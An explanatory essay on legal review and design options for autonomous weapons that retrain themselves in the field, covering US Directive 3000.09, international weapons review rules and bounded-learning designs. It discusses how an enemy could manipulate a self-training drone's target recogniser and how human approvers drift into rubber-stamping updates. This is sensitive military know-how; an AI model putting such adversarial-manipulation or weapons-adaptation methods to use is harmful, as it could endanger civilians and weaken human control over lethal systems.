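The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted. It is not publicly clear whether the department met it, and the January 2023 text appears to be the latest available.

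The 2023 directive covers weapon systems that can select and engage targets by themselves, as well as semi-autonomous ones that engage only targets an operator has selected. After a system's initial operational testing, any change must go through "appropriate" verification and testing to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools where feasible. If the system gains a new or revised operating state, they may have to test how it behaves in that state, and a change in how it moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

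The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of a weapon whose operating state changes through machine learning, which would have to be tested again, though the directive's passages on retesting do not name machine learning. On that reading, a drone could not legitimately retrain its target recogniser in flight and keep attacking unless automated onboard tests counted as appropriate. The directive leaves much of that decision to the Pentagon's director of operational testing.

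Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with some exceptions. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This complicates self-training, because the system would be learning from new enemy countermeasures. The original approval might cover a small update for stripes but not a system that had adapted to six different disguises.

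The directive also requires testers to confirm that people can rapidly reprogram an AI system's algorithms on new data. Before fielding, officials must check that this can be done in time to correct unintended behaviour. The directive therefore seems to favour fast, tested updates over unobserved ones.

The strictest requirements have several exceptions. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so a surveillance drone could retrain its recogniser without breaching it, although other policies would still apply. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment need no senior approval, which probably covers some jammers. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for any weapon, though Congress must now be told of each waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the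 ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons.

The presidential memorandum may create another obstacle. It tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system on which US forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. The drafters were probably thinking of suppliers and hackers, but an enemy who teaches a self-training drone to ignore a certain kind of truck has also modified it, even without access to its software.

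Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the armed services acquire or modify an autonomous weapon.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has long advised states to review modified weapons as well as new ones. In 2021 it also recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The recommendation is not binding, but if states adopted it, a weapon that rewrote its own targeting during an attack would be among the hardest to justify. A system that learned within narrow, well-understood limits might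 still be allowed.

Britain has ratified the protocol, so Article 36 binds it. Its defence ministry's rules on AI, issued in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936, require "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional development website. The ministry's wider policy describes meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, and for clear human responsibility. Under these standards someone must be responsible for a weapon, but they don't specify whether a person has to approve each update or only the decision to let the system learn.

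### What remains disputed about reviewing a weapon that learns

Lawyers and engineers disagree about when learning counts as a modification. If every parameter change counts, a self-training weapon would need a new review every few minutes, which would effectively ban it. If only a change of function counts, the recogniser could change greatly without ever triggering a review, because its function would still be to find trucks.

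As a compromise, reviewers could approve a range of behaviour and require a new review whenever the system leaves it. That would work for a jammer with limits on power and frequency, which instruments can measure. It is harder for a drone's recogniser, because a limit such as "does not mistake civilian vehicles for military ones" applies to every vehicle the drone might encounter. The drone can't measure whether it has left the approved range, because that would require identifying its own errors.

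Reviewers also have to decide which weapon they are reviewing. If ten thousand drones leave the factory with the same software but learn separately, each becomes a slightly different weapon. Feldman and colleagues would welcome this diversity insofar as it confuses the enemy, but it would also make it impossible to infer one drone's behaviour from a test of another.

The scope of the US directive is disputed too. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted in July 2026 that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and called for the pending update to tighten the definitions. Bondar and Mande want the definition to include software that selects targets and directs weapons from elsewhere. This matters for self-training because much of the learning would probably happen in central software rather than on individual drones. Under their definition, a central recogniser that picked targets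 without further human intervention would need the same review as an armed drone.

### Designs between a frozen model and a free one

An armed force can let a fielded model change within limits. The table compares unrestricted self-training with four designs that do this. The times and risks are rough judgements, since nobody has tested these designs against each other.

| Design | Time to answer a new attack | Main risk |
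|---|---|---|
| Learning offline, with human approval | Hours to weeks | The enemy profits from the delay, or approval becomes a formality |
| Choosing among pre-tested countermeasures | Seconds | None of them fits, or the enemy provokes the wrong choice |
| Learning within fixed bounds | Seconds to hours | The bounds are too tight to help or too loose to protect |
| Learning only in sensing or jamming | Seconds to hours | The changes affect target selection indirectly |
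| Unrestricted self-training | Seconds to hours | The enemy or chance can change any part of the system's behaviour |

**Learning offline with human approval** suits the striped-truck case best. The drones send back pictures or carry them home. A team then retrains the recogniser and tests it on both civilian lorries and military trucks. The team could work at a forward base with one good computer and a stored set of test images, which would remove much of the delay in delivery.

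People who approve a system's updates may stop checking them. Feldman and colleagues describe how an operator who often sees the correct option at the top of a list will begin to pick it automatically, becoming a "rubber stamp". An engineer who has approved forty good updates may well approve the next one the same way. Feldman and colleagues propose that known individuals act as the system's "mentors" and train it for the current deployment, so that others can trace what it learned to a particular person. Similarly, whoever approves an update could also sign for the examples used to train it.

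**Choosing among pre-tested countermeasures** is much faster than retraining, and ships with the Aegis combat system already work this way. Before a ship deploys, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission and prepares packages of automated behaviour, which the captain can then activate. Feldman and colleagues compare combat between machines to hand-to-hand fighting, where fighters rely on trained reflexes because they have no time to search for new moves. By the same reasoning, a weapon should finish its training before combat.

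A drone could carry one recogniser trained to detect trucks painted with stripes, another for trucks under netting and a third for trucks covered in mud. Testers could try all three recognisers and all six possible switches between them. The drone would have no recogniser trained for trucks painted with spots. The enemy might also learn to trigger a switch, for instance by parking a few striped wrecks where the drone will see them and then moving the real trucks under netting.

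**Learning within fixed bounds** lets the system make new countermeasures but limits how far they can go. Some of these limits can guarantee that learning won't change certain labels. In Haigh's design, only the final layer, Wφ(x) + b, learns. If engineers scale the features so that φ(x) never has a length above 1, keep the offsets b fixed, and keep the list of weights for each class within a distance of 0.1 from its tested value, no score can change by more than 0.1. If the tested version scored an object's leading class more than 0.2 above every other, the leader could lose at most 0.1 and a rival could gain at most 0.1, so no permitted update could change the label, however long the enemy tries to mislead the system.

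Testers could therefore list the civilian vehicles in their image collection whose classification no permitted update can change. The same bounds also make some mistakes impossible to correct. If the tested recogniser gives a striped truck 0.55 for "road" and 0.45 for "truck", learning can correct the mistake. If it gives 0.9 for "road" and 0.3 for "truck", no permitted update can. Looser bounds would let the system learn more but protect fewer civilian vehicles, so somebody has to choose a numerical limit that balances responsiveness against trustworthiness.

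**Limiting self-training to sensing or jamming** keeps it out of the decision to fire. This fits the evidence on speed, because jammers and radar receivers have the least time to respond. They can also sometimes observe whether a response worked. Mistakes would usually do less harm than a misdirected missile, but a jammer that blocked an ambulance service's radio or a friendly unit's radar could still get people killed.

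For a drone with a camera, sensing and target selection are hard to separate. Suppose a drone is allowed to learn how to clean up its images but not how to classify them. If the learned filter removes stripes, the frozen classifier will start to detect striped trucks, but it may also misclassify striped market awnings as trucks. Engineers would have to decide which learning to allow by how it affects firing decisions, whichever part of the software does the learning.

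One way to do that is to limit what the learning part can do. It could draw an operator's attention to a possible striped truck, or stop the drone from firing, but it could never authorise a shot. An enemy who misled it could still flood operators with alerts or protect a few trucks by making them look like ambulances, but couldn't teach the drone to attack a new kind of target.

For the striped trucks, a force could combine these designs. On the day an operator first notices the stripes, surveillance drones could start flagging striped vehicles for people to check, while attack drones kept their tested recogniser. That night, a team at the base could retrain the recogniser on the pictures from all the drones, test it and load it by cable before the morning's flights. Attack drones that flew in the meantime would miss some trucks. If the force couldn't accept that, it could send attack drones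 only against targets an operator had already confirmed.
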